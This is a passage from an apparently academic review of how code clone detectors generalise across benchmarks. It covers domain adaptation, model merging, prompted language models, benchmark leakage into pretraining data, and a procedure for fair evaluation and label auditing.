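vector(c₁ … c_k) = Σ ((k − i + 1) / k) · e(cᵢ)

Here e(cᵢ) is the vector of the i-th character. For `sum`, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. A new name such as `sums` gets a similar vector.

ASTNN gained nothing from the same feature. Liu and colleagues suggest that ASTNN, which reads code as a sequence, depends more on the meaning of whole words, which character-based vectors capture less well. TBCCD relies more on the shape of the syntax tree. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

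All of these results come from contest problems in one collection, so they show that the changes help with new tasks, but not whether the changes help with a new benchmark.

### Labels from the target benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tried adding human feedback, in a procedure known as active learning:

1. Train a detector on the labelled source pairs.
2. Run it on unlabelled pairs from the target.
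3. Pick the pairs whose clone probability is closest to 0.5 and have people label them.
4. Retrain the detector on the source pairs and all the new labels, then return to step 2.

In one experiment, ASTNN was first trained on 15 OJClone problems, then adapted to a different 15. F1 on the target problems rose from about 0.52 to about 0.96 after about 3,600 labels, matching a model trained on 30,000 labelled target pairs. Randomly choosing which pairs to label worked much less well. Results were similar when the initial training used 89 problems instead of 15.

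This experiment used existing labels, so nobody had to label pairs for it. Mehrotra (2024), in *Decoding the DNA of Code*, reports that labelling 1,000 pairs from Apache projects took 60 to 70 hours. At that rate, 3,600 pairs would take 216 to 252 hours. The final F1 is an in-benchmark score, since the new labels and the test pairs cover the same 15 problems.

The simplest option is to continue training on labelled pairs from the target dataset. Arshad and colleagues did this with CodeBERT and report that recall improved by 22% on SemanticCloneBench and 30% on their Android data. But a model can also raise its recall by labelling more pairs as clones, so these figures don't prove that it got better at telling clones from non-clones. Inoue and Higo provide better evidence. When they trained GPT-3.5 further on FEMPD, its precision rose while its recall barely changed.

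Khajezade, Fard and Shehata (2022) proposed reducing the number of labels with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new problem or programming language from a few examples. However many labels are used, success on the target is not evidence that the model will work on a third benchmark. This may not matter to a team that wants to search only its own code.

### Adapting without labels

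Unsupervised domain adaptation uses code pairs from the target dataset but not their labels. In the usual adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, predicts from a pair's features which dataset the pair came from. The detector learns to classify the source pairs while producing features that make this prediction hard. If it succeeds, a classifier that works on the source features may also work on the target features. This training is meant to reduce the divergence in the previous section's error bound.

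Mehrotra argues that this is too crude for code clones. A source clone pair might delete directories, while a target clone pair registers software modules. Forcing the features of both datasets into the same region could match clones in one with non-clones in the other. Her method, CLODIA, adds an intermediate step:

- A feature network, taken from an existing clone detector, converts each pair into a feature vector.
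- A transfer module then alters the vectors of the source pairs only.
- One discriminator compares the altered source vectors with the target vectors. The feature network trains to fool it, which moves the target vectors towards the altered source vectors.
- Another discriminator compares the original source vectors with the target vectors, and the feature network trains to keep these two groups apart.
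- Two classifiers learn the source labels, one from the original vectors and one from the altered ones.

Another penalty keeps the features close to those of a network trained on the source alone, so that the target vectors don't all collapse into a few patterns. According to the thesis, the classifier for the original vectors makes the final decision, which is odd because training aligns the target vectors with the altered ones.

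Mehrotra applied CLODIA to HOLMES (a graph network that uses the dependencies between statements), TBCCD, and two versions of FA-AST. The datasets were BigCloneBench, solutions to 100 Google Code Jam problems, and 445 pairs from Apache projects. Mehrotra adapted the detectors on 60% of the target data, without labels, and tested them on the other 40%. The table gives F1 for two of the detectors. "Best rival" is the best of five other adaptation methods.

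| Source → target | Always "clone" | HOLMES alone | HOLMES, best rival | HOLMES, CLODIA | FA-AST+GMN alone | FA-AST+GMN, CLODIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam → other Code Jam problems | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Code Jam → BigCloneBench | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| BigCloneBench → Code Jam | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Code Jam → Apache | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
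| BigCloneBench → Apache | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

CLODIA raised F1 by an average of 45 points across four detectors and five transfers. These are the largest gains of any method here, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. If each test portion had the same class mix as its full dataset, as the always-clone column assumes, all 20 unadapted results have a precision below the share of clones, which is worse than guessing. HOLMES, for example, labelled 44% of the clones in BigCloneBench and about 64% of the non-clones as clones, so reversing its answers would have improved it. Other studies mostly found transferred detectors near chance or somewhat above it. Something about the set-up may have lowered the unadapted scores, which would inflate the gains.

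The scores after adaptation don't depend on that starting point. HOLMES with CLODIA scores well above the always-clone baseline on every target except Code Jam, where its lead is about 8 points after training on BigCloneBench. FA-AST+GMN only matches the baseline there.

The Apache set has only about 178 test pairs, and its definition of a clone seems loose. Mehrotra sampled 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 pairs that 450 methods can form, and the labellers accepted 145 as clones. If the sample was random, about one in seven pairs of methods from these projects would be clones, which is hard to believe under a strict definition. In one of the thesis's examples of a semantic clone, one method adds a module and the other adds an application, and the two share most of their statements.

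CLODIA uses no target labels, so it needs no new labelling, but it also can't detect that the target defines clones differently. It has to be retrained for each new target. It could also make errors when the proportion of clones differs greatly between source and target. If half of the source pairs are clones and only 1% of the target pairs are, fully aligning the two sets of features would make many target non-clones look like source clones. Mehrotra's datasets contain between 33% and 50% clones, so they don't test this.

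### Merging specialist models

Model merging combines detectors already trained on different benchmarks. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of UniXcoder on BigCloneBench and another on CLCDSA, the set of Java and Python contest solutions. For each copy, they subtracted the original pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights. The difference, called a task vector, is the change fine-tuning made to the weights.

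The simplest way to merge the copies is to add both task vectors to the original model, but their changes sometimes conflict. TIES, the method Roy and colleagues recommend, handles this in three steps. It sets the smallest changes to zero, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and adds up only the changes with that sign. Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights by +0.5, −0.3 and +0.01 in one copy, and by +0.3, +0.4 and −0.6 in the other. TIES drops the +0.01 because it is too small, and the −0.3 because the other copy's change to that weight, +0.4, is larger and has the opposite sign. Multiplying the remaining changes by one half and adding them for each weight gives +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3.

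WUDI, another merging method, instead solves an optimisation problem for each layer to limit interference between the task vectors. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three training runs for TIES and WUDI.

| Model | BigCloneBench | CLCDSA | GPTCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder trained on BigCloneBench | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.390 |
| UniXcoder trained on CLCDSA | 0.259 | 0.924 | 0.410 |
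| UniXcoder trained on both | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.151 |
| UniXcoder, merged with TIES | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.450 |
| UniXcoder, merged with WUDI | 0.935 | 0.863 | 0.248 |
| CodeBERT trained on BigCloneBench | 0.894 | 0.464 | 0.450 |
| CodeBERT, merged with TIES | 0.801 | 0.746 | 0.609 |

Merging works well for its main purpose, producing one detector that handles both kinds of pair. The merge itself takes under five minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no training data, which helps if two companies can share models but not code. But someone must first train a specialist on labelled data for each benchmark, and all the specialists must start from the same pretrained model. Task vectors from two UniXcoder copies had the same sign on 59.5% of the weights, compared with 50.4% between UniXcoder and CodeBERT, which is about what chance would produce. Merging across the two models gave weaker and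 less stable results.

Only the GPTCloneBench scores are zero-shot, because the specialist models had trained on the benchmarks in the first two columns. Roy and colleagues report that merged models generalise up to four times better on GPTCloneBench than the jointly trained model, based on F1 scores of 0.609 and 0.151.

The precision figures don't support that claim. Half of the GPTCloneBench test pairs are clones, and the UniXcoder merge had a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 0.468, so it classified about 51% of pairs correctly. The jointly trained model had almost the same precision, 0.517, but a recall of only 0.089. Both were close to guessing, and the merged model had higher recall because it labeled more pairs as clones. The same may be true of the CodeBERT merge, since a model with a precision of 0.5 would get an F1 of 0.609 by labeling 78% of all pairs as clones. Every model in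 the table has a lower F1 on this benchmark than the 0.667 it would get by labeling every pair a clone.

Roy and colleagues also built models by taking each layer from one of the specialists. One such merge of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored an F1 of 0.528 on GPTCloneBench, again with a precision near one half (0.507).

### Training without non-clones

Contrastive training depends on its non-clones, and the earlier sections showed how much these vary between benchmarks. Marchezan and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on clone pairs. This creates another difficulty, because a model could make every clone pair identical by giving all code the same vector. Their loss, taken from an image-recognition method called VICReg, prevents this with two extra terms:

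L = λ · invariance + μ · variance + ν · covariance

The invariance term pulls the vectors of a clone pair together. The variance term keeps the values in each dimension spread out across a batch of snippets, and the covariance term discourages dimensions from repeating one another. Marchezan and colleagues set the three weights to 34, 36 and 1.

The full model, LWVIC4Code, applies this loss at every layer of CodeBERT. The loss at layer l of L has weight (l/L)², so in a 12-layer network the sixth layer counts a quarter as much as the last. Another term penalises large changes between the vectors of neighbouring layers.

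Most published results are scores on the same benchmark the model was trained on. On GPTCloneBench's Java pairs, LWVIC4Code got an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.804 for CodeBERT with Kitsios and colleagues' contrastive training. On Kamino, a set of about 79,000 Python clone pairs written by language models, LWVIC4Code got 0.926 and CodeBERT with the contrastive training got 0.873. For each model, Marchezan and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the test data, so all these scores are somewhat optimistic.

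The improvement does not seem to come from applying the loss at multiple layers. A version that applied it only to the last layer had a higher F1 than the full model on all four GPTCloneBench languages and on Kamino. The largest difference was on C, at 0.928 versus 0.866. The last-layer version also beat the researchers' simpler model, VIC4Code, which also uses only the last layer but takes the vector of a single summary token instead of averaging over all the code tokens. Averaging may therefore matter more than the extra layers.

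In one experiment that does cross benchmarks, LWVIC4Code was trained only on Kamino's Python pairs and tested on GPTCloneBench's pairs in other languages. Peak F1 was above 0.8 on Java, 0.925 on C#, and just over 0.7 on C. These peaks again depend on thresholds chosen with the test labels. On Java and C#, however, the scores were fairly stable for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.75, so a rough guess at the threshold might have been enough.

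These scores are high for a new benchmark and new languages, but language models wrote the clones in both datasets, which may make the transfer easier. Marchezan and colleagues also did not run the contrastive model in this experiment, so the results don't show that leaving out non-clones improves transfer. They did not use BigCloneBench at all.

### The methods compared

| Method | Target data used | Result on new tasks or benchmarks | Main cost |
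|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | None in training | CodeBERT from 0.66 to 0.84 F1 on SemanticCloneBench; little or no gain in several other tests | Labelled source pairs |
| More varied training tasks | None | ASTNN from 0.44 to 0.61 F1 on new OJClone problems | Finding and labelling more tasks |
| Names built from characters | None | TBCCD from 0.31 to 0.48 F1 on new OJClone problems; no gain for ASTNN | Very little |
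| Human feedback | About 3,600 labelled pairs | ASTNN from about 0.52 to 0.96 F1 on new OJClone problems | Probably over 200 hours of labelling |
| Further training on the target | Labelled pairs | CodeBERT's recall up 22% and 30% on two benchmarks | Labels for each target |
| CLODIA | 60% of the pairs, without labels | HOLMES from 0.35 to 0.72 F1 on Code Jam and from 0.24 to 0.71 on Apache, after training on BigCloneBench | Retraining for each target |
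| Merging with TIES | None from GPTCloneBench | CodeBERT from 0.45 to 0.61 F1 on GPTCloneBench, below the always-clone baseline | A trained specialist for each domain |
| LWVIC4Code | Test labels, to choose the threshold | Up to 0.925 F1 on GPTCloneBench's C# pairs, with no rival method for comparison | Many clone pairs for training |

Contrastive training is the only zero-shot method that has improved scores on more than one unseen benchmark. It improved ASTNN in all four cross-benchmark tests, which used SemanticCloneBench, BigCloneBench and OJClone as targets, and clearly improved CodeBERT in three. In the fourth, on OJClone, CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69, although it found 71% of the clones instead of 21% once the swapped precision and recall figures are corrected. But each model trained on BigCloneBench was tested on only one other benchmark, SemanticCloneBench, whose non-clones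 are answers to unrelated questions and should be easy to reject. Nobody has yet tested a contrastive model trained on BigCloneBench on FEMPD or SeSaMe, where the non-clones are much closer to clones.

CLODIA and further training also improved results on more than one target, but both used target data. CLODIA's gains on Code Jam and Apache come from a single thesis. Arshad and colleagues' gains from further training, on SemanticCloneBench and Android code, are in recall.

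## Do large language models transfer better?

Large language models do about as well as trained detectors on contest code, even without training on the benchmarks' clone labels. They do much worse than trained detectors on BigCloneBench, and often worse than the always-clone baseline. This is probably in large part because they don't follow BigCloneBench's rule for what counts as a clone.

Researchers prompt a large language model with two snippets and an instruction in plain English, sometimes with a few examples, and it answers "clone" or "not a clone". Unlike the detectors in the earlier sections, it has not been fitted to one benchmark's labels, so it has no source benchmark to transfer from. But its pretraining data may include code from the benchmark it is tested on, so a high score could partly come from memorization.

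### Examples from the same task or another one

Besides their trained detectors, Kitsios and colleagues tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's output). To limit the cost, they used 404 pairs drawn at random from their balanced selection of BigCloneBench. Each prompt contained a definition of a clone, one example each of a clone pair and a non-clone pair, and the pair to classify. The model had to output an explanation before its classification.

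The examples came from the same functionality as the pair to classify in the "seen" condition, and from other functionalities in the "unseen" condition. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Model | Seen | Unseen | Unseen, contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

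The language models' F1 fell by an average of 3 points between the first two conditions, compared with 31 points for the trained detectors in their own tests. Kitsios and colleagues conclude that language models generalise better to unseen functionalities.

The comparison is uneven, though. The 31-point figure includes tests on a different benchmark, on which the language models were not tested here. On new functionalities within BigCloneBench, the trained detectors' F1 was about 18 points lower on average than in the random-split control. The change was also much smaller for the language models, since it replaced only two example pairs in a prompt, whereas for CodeBERT it removed all 200 labelled pairs for the tested functionality from the training data.

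The language models also scored too low to have much room for a drop. About half of the 404 pairs should be clones, so the always-clone baseline gets an F1 of about 0.67, and only the distilled DeepSeek model beat it in the first two conditions. Llama's accuracy was slightly higher with examples from other functionalities, but the two-point difference is only about eight pairs.

CodeBERT did better than all three on unfamiliar BigCloneBench tasks, with an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. Kitsios and colleagues rate the two kinds of model as on par because they average this result with CodeBERT's much lower F1 scores in the cross-benchmark tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores all come from an older generation of language models.

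The last column shows the effect of contrastive prompting, which Kitsios and colleagues adapted from work on detecting security vulnerabilities. In a contrastive prompt, the clone example and the non-clone example share a snippet, whereas in the ordinary prompt they have none in common. Pairing the same snippet with both a clone and a non-clone is meant to highlight what separates the two cases.

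With the contrastive prompt, F1 rose by 5 points for Llama and 3 for GPT-4o, both statistically significant, and by an insignificant 1 point for the distilled DeepSeek model. But accuracy rose by only one point for Llama and GPT-4o, and fell by one for DeepSeek. Llama's recall rose from 0.50 to 0.60 while its precision fell from 0.78 to 0.73, and GPT-4o's recall and precision changed in the same way. The prompt's main effect was apparently to make the models answer "clone" more often.

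### Newer models on three benchmarks

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested four language models on code pairs from BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam and OJClone, as part of their study of code rewriting. They gave the models no examples and always used the same instruction, which was to consider the overall structure and logic and decide whether the two snippets perform a similar task. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters. Jev returns a score instead of text, and the researchers counted a pair as a clone if the score reached 0.5.

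The table lists precision, recall and F1 on the original, unmodified code.

| Model | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 1.00 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.99 / 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 / 0.27 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.985 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.89 / 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.96 / 0.18 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Jev | 0.84 / 0.26 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.995 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.94 |

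The last three models score close to the trained detectors on the contest code. CodeBERT, trained separately for each benchmark, scored 0.94 on Code Jam and 0.997 on OJClone. It also scored 0.94 on BigCloneBench, where none of the language models scored above 0.55.

The precision and recall figures for the last three models imply that half of the BigCloneBench test pairs were clones. A baseline that labels every pair a clone would therefore get an F1 score of 0.67, well above the scores of these models. The models were still somewhat better than guessing, with accuracy between 58% and 61%.

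Llama-3.1-8B had the highest F1 on BigCloneBench and the lowest on both contest sets. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the lowest F1 on BigCloneBench and the highest on OJClone. This reversal suggests that BigCloneBench measures a different ability from the contest sets.

### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's errors on BigCloneBench suggest that the labels are a large part of the problem. The model found only 88 of 500 labelled clones, but it wrongly flagged only 4 of 500 non-clones. With the same prompt, it found 97% of the clones on Code Jam with no false positives. A model that separates contest solutions this well can presumably compare two Java methods, so it seems to be applying a stricter definition of a clone than BigCloneBench does.

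A stricter rule would reject most of the benchmark's clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 of its least similar clone pairs and found that about 93% did not share a main purpose. Nobody has measured that rate for the subset in this test, but a recall of 18% is not obviously too low.

GPT-4o's answers also seem to depend on the definition in the prompt. When Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul gave it their main-purpose definition, its answers differed from theirs on only 12 of those 406 pairs. They had accepted about 27 as clones, so GPT-4o accepted at most 39, or about 10%. Kitsios and colleagues define clones more loosely, as snippets that implement the same functionality, and in their test GPT-4o accepted 51% to 57% of the labelled clones.

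However, the two tests also used different pairs. More than half of the 406 pairs came from Copy File, where the labels are especially doubtful, while Kitsios and colleagues used their balanced selection. Neither study ran the same pairs under both definitions, so the effect of the definition is uncertain. The high agreement with Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that rejected every pair would have matched their judgement about 93% of the time.

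Kitsios and colleagues also suspect that the definition of a clone affects the scores. When they repeated their experiments on OJClone, the language models' F1 was between 95% and 99% with either prompt, which they attribute to OJClone's stricter and less ambiguous definition.

OJClone's non-clones are also easier to recognize than those in Kitsios and colleagues' BigCloneBench selection, where the rejected methods matched the same keyword searches as the accepted ones. This difference matters less in Xu and colleagues' test because their BigCloneBench pairs follow the CodeXGLUE split, where most non-clones probably come from different tasks, as in OJClone. The language models still missed most of the clones in that test.

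The labels can't explain all of the errors. Assuming half of the pairs were clones, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 22% of the non-clones in Kitsios and colleagues' unseen condition, and the distilled DeepSeek model wrongly flagged about 32%. A model that was only following a stricter rule would flag fewer non-clones, so most of these are probably real mistakes, though some of the rejected methods may have been rejected wrongly.

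A threshold of 0.5 is too strict for Jev on BigCloneBench. Its F1 there was only 0.40, but its AUC was 0.83, so its scores separate the labelled clones from the non-clones fairly well. On the rewritten version of the same test, choosing the best threshold raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.78, although a user could not count on the full gain because finding that threshold required the test labels.

These results don't show how prompted models would do on the other Java benchmarks in Heinze's study, because Xu and colleagues used none of them and Kitsios and colleagues report language-model scores only for BigCloneBench and OJClone. In an older study by Inoue and Higo, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 0.68 on FEMPD before further training, about 7 points above what labeling every pair a clone would score. A strict clone definition like FEMPD's therefore does not by itself make a benchmark easy for a language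 model.

### Conflicting results on GPTCloneBench

Two 2026 studies tested prompted models on the Java part of GPTCloneBench and got very different results.

| Study | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Roy and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Marchezan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
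| Marchezan and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Marchezan and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (9.65B) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Roy and colleagues gave large language models the same 10,000 pairs they had used for their trained detectors and asked for a one-word answer. Qwen2.5-Coder was right about 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-Coder labelled only 510 pairs as clones. It did not answer in the required format in 13.6% of cases, and Roy and colleagues counted those answers as "not a clone".

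They conclude that their merged CodeBERT detector outperforms both language models. Its F1 of 0.609 is the highest of the three, but all three score below the always-clone baseline.

The difference may be partly because the models in the second study are newer, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, can reason at length before answering. Differences in the code pairs tested may explain more. Roy and colleagues' trained and merged UniXcoder detectors also had a precision of only 0.48 to 0.52 on their 10,000 pairs, although the non-clones were supposed to have different functionality. Since such different models all did little better than guessing, the pairs may be unusually hard or partly mislabelled, so Roy and colleagues' result is weak evidence about language models in general.

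The models Marchezan and colleagues tested did less well on GPTCloneBench's C pairs, where DeepSeek-R1 got an F1 of 0.72 and Qwen3.5 only 0.46. DeepSeek-R1's best result was an F1 of 0.96 on Kamino, the set of Python clones written by language models. However, Marchezan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage there because it was one of the models that wrote those clones.

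Language models are also slow at comparing code. Roy and colleagues measured 0.189 seconds per pair for Qwen2.5-Coder on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, comparing all 9,126 methods of the CodeXGLUE subset with one another would take about three months. For large searches, a language model is therefore more practical for checking pairs that a faster tool has already selected.

### What the models may have read in pretraining

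In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) looked for code from 83 software engineering benchmarks in the pretraining data of StarCoder, an open language model for code. They chose StarCoder partly because its pretraining data is public. The data comes from GitHub repositories and includes about 20 million Java files.

An automatic search first flagged a benchmark sample and a pretraining file as near-duplicates if they shared at least 70% of their short token sequences. Two people then checked each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. A sample counted as leaked if it was an exact copy or equivalent code, such as a copy with renamed variables.

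BigCloneBench had the second-highest leakage ratio of the 83 benchmarks. Of its 912 samples, 508 (55.7%) had leaked, compared with an average of 2.8% for Java benchmarks. Of the leaked samples, 504 matched files in a single repository, `cragkhit/elasticsearch`.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the original benchmark drew on the Elasticsearch project, but they could not download its source collection to check. It seems more likely that the repository held copies of the benchmark's methods as separate files, perhaps for testing a clone search tool. An ordinary source file contains much more than one method, so it would seldom be 70% similar to a single benchmark method.

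The figure of 912 is also the number of methods that appear to make up the CodeXGLUE test set. The samples are therefore almost certainly single methods, and the 55.7% is a share of methods, not of labelled pairs. If these are the same methods, the test pairs divide as follows:

| Methods found in StarCoder's data | Test pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 128,778 | 31% |
| One | 205,232 | 49% |
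| Neither | 81,406 | 20% |

A model that has seen a method in training hasn't necessarily seen its clone labels. A label depends on whether a judge accepted both methods as implementations of the same functionality, and the text of the methods doesn't include that decision. A model could reproduce a file-copying method and an FTP upload word for word without having learned that they are labeled as clones in BigCloneBench. Familiar code may still be easier to interpret, but the low BigCloneBench scores suggest that any advantage is small for the models tested so far.

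Zhou and colleagues measured how leakage affects scores only for code generation, where a leaked sample can contain the answer itself. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only about 45 leaked problems, which may also be easier than average. The result can't be carried over to clone detection.

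Leakage may also affect some models more than others. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* compares how eight open models handle inputs they have probably seen and new ones, across 19 benchmarks. On some of these benchmarks, StarCoder was much more sensitive to the difference than QwenCoder.

Contest benchmarks may be more exposed to this issue than BigCloneBench. Public repositories often store contest solutions under the problem's name, and in OJClone and Code Jam, two programs are clones if they solve the same problem. A model that has memorised which problem a program solves therefore has something close to the label. Zhou and colleagues did not check either collection, but Kitsios and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation could have raised their OJClone scores.

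Xu and colleagues' rewritten programs provide a rough check for memorisation, because heavily edited code no longer matches any text a model has memorised. On OJClone, applying all 51 changes lowered F1 by only 1 to 3 points for Jev, GPT-OSS and Llama, so these models probably did not depend on recognising the exact text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14 points on OJClone and 41 on Code Jam. On Code Jam it still raised no false alarms, but its recall fell from 0.97 to 0.40. It may have relied on familiar code, or long, oddly written programs may simply be harder to compare. The trained detectors lost at least 52 points on Code Jam after the same changes.

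## How can generalisation be tested fairly?

In a fair test, researchers choose the definition of a clone, the training data and the threshold before they look at the target benchmark's labels, then score the detector on several benchmarks that share that definition. None of the studies described so far does all of this. Heinze's study comes closest, with four held-out benchmarks, three conventional detectors and ROC curves, but it lacks a label audit, uncertainty intervals and a test with changed names.

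### The procedure

1. State what counts as a clone, for instance "two methods with the same main purpose". Without this, nobody can tell a worse model from a changed definition, which was most of CodeBERT's problem on FEMPD.
2. Choose test sets whose labels follow that definition, and read a sample of the labels. Otherwise the detector loses points for correct answers.
3. Remove duplicates. Strip comments and layout, replace variable names, and look for training methods that also occur in a test set. FEMPD and BigCloneBench both draw on IJADataset, so this is a real risk. Deleting the training copy is better than deleting the test copy, because the test then stays comparable with other papers.
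4. Split the training benchmark by functionality and method, not by pair. A split by pair rewards a model for remembering individual methods. The validation set should also consist of unseen tasks, since a model chosen on familiar tasks may suit only those. Overlapping functionalities, such as Copy File and Copy Directory, belong on the same side of the split.
5. Hold out whole benchmarks. A model can do well in step 4 through habits that work across one benchmark, such as treating any pair with a short, tidy exemplar as a non-clone. Nobody should use the held-out data to choose a model, a setting or a prompt.
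6. Fix the threshold on the validation set. A threshold tuned on the target's labels gives a score that a user without labels could not get. It is still worth reporting separately, as Xu and colleagues do, because the difference between the two scores shows how much a better threshold would recover.
7. Report AUC, MCC, recall and the false-positive rate beside F1, which depends heavily on the class mix. Print the four counts of the confusion matrix too. Readers can then recompute everything, and they would have noticed at once that Kitsios and colleagues had probably swapped two columns.
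8. Include the always-clone baseline and a conventional detector, the latter over its whole range of thresholds. An off-the-shelf embedding model is a useful third comparison. If the trained detector can't beat it, the clone training has probably added nothing.
9. Repeat the test with identifier names abstracted, to find out how much of the score depends on them.
10. Give each score an interval that allows for methods shared between pairs.

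In step 9, random names are safer than giving every program the names `var1`, `var2` and so on, because shared names make any two programs look more alike than before. Xu and colleagues have released a tool that renames identifiers, but a tester who wants the stricter condition of AbsBigCloneBench also has to replace type names. Checking that renaming hasn't broken a method is hard if the method can't run outside its project.

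### Choosing test sets

The 2026 version of Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's study reviews the alternatives to BigCloneBench. The table covers the main kinds.

| Kind of test set | Examples and sizes | What makes a pair a clone | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest solutions | CodeNet (13.9 million programs), Google Code Jam (2.4 million), OJClone (52,000) | Both programs solve the same problem | No ready-made pairs; easy non-clones; unlike production code |
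| Forum answers | SemanticCloneBench (4,000 clone pairs, 1,000 of them in Java) | Both snippets answer the same question | No non-clones |
| Test-verified methods | FEMPD (1,342 clone pairs, 852 non-clone pairs) | Both methods return the same output for the same input | Narrow range of methods |
| Judged production code | SeSaMe (857 rated pairs) | People rated the methods as similar | Very few clear clones |

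Contest data may be too easy. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tried seven off-the-shelf embedding models on several sets of solutions to programming problems, and the AUC was mostly 0.99 or higher. The lowest, on Google Code Jam programs, was still 0.936. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a trained detector is good, and contest sets are poor at ranking strong detectors. They can still expose weak ones, such as the models in Heinze's study, which did badly on CodeNet. Pairing solutions to similar problems as non-clones might make these sets harder.

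Forum answers have a similar weakness, because their non-clones are usually answers to unrelated questions. GPTCloneBench, which is derived from the same answers, includes 19,288 pairs labelled "false semantic", but these are Type-1 and Type-2 clones, excluded only because their text is too similar. A tester who used them as non-clones would penalise a detector for recognising nearly identical code.

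FEMPD has the hardest non-clones but covers a narrow range of methods. Higo left out methods that return nothing, methods with a single statement, and methods that use types outside two standard Java packages. Methods that call others in the same class are also missing because they would not compile alone.

FEMPD also contains a shortcut. In 53.1% of its clone pairs, the parameters and return value are all primitive types such as `int`, compared with 37.2% of its non-clone pairs. A rule that ignores the method bodies and labels a pair as a clone exactly when all these types are primitive would have a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.53. FA-AST+GMN, which had the highest precision of Heinze's five neural models on FEMPD, scored 0.70 and 0.54.

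SeSaMe is the closest of these to the everyday use of a clone detector, but it is small. With the 66 clones that Heinze kept, a measured recall of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.65, so the set can reveal only large differences between detectors. The Clone Oracle, an older set of judged C functions from 2014, also has 66 clones, only nine of them Type-4.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend GPTCloneBench and FEMPD for small tests and contest data for large ones. I think FEMPD is a poor match for their criterion of a shared main purpose. Some of its non-clones, such as the two array comparisons that behave differently only when given an empty array, have the same main purpose by any ordinary reading. FEMPD is the right choice for testing a claim about equivalent behaviour, and its results should be kept separate from those of the other datasets.

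They also warn that nobody has examined any of these datasets as thoroughly as BigCloneBench. Less scrutiny may partly explain why the alternatives look better. They advise checking the licence before reusing CodeNet or other data from the AtCoder contest site.

### Auditing the labels

The number of pairs to read in an audit depends mainly on the margin of error. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used this formula:

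n = N z² p(1 − p) / (e²(N − 1) + z² p(1 − p))

N is the number of labelled pairs, p is the expected share of wrong labels, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The share of wrong labels is unknown before the audit, so they set p to 0.5, which requires the largest sample. The term z²p(1 − p) is then 3.8416 × 0.25 = 0.9604. For the 8,498,894 pairs in WT3/T4 and a margin of five percentage points,

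n = 8,498,894 × 0.9604 / (0.0025 × 8,498,893 + 0.9604) = 384.14

This rounds up to 385 pairs. Small datasets need fewer. The formula gives 278 for SemanticCloneBench's 1,000 Java clones and 57 for SeSaMe's 66 pairs, so an auditor could reasonably read all 66. The five-point margin of error is the worst case. If about 5% of the labels in a sample of 385 are wrong, the margin is only about two points.

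A label audit needs separate samples of clones and non-clones, because their labels usually come from different procedures. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul audited only clone labels, so they knew while judging that every pair was labelled a clone. Mixing the two samples and hiding the labels from the judges would remove that source of bias.

If the benchmark groups its code by functionality, the sample should include at least two pairs from each group, because variation within a group can't be estimated from one pair. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul had only one pair from many groups, so they had to assume the largest possible variance for each of those groups. They also weighted each functionality by its share of the benchmark so that the extra pairs from small functionalities would not count too much.

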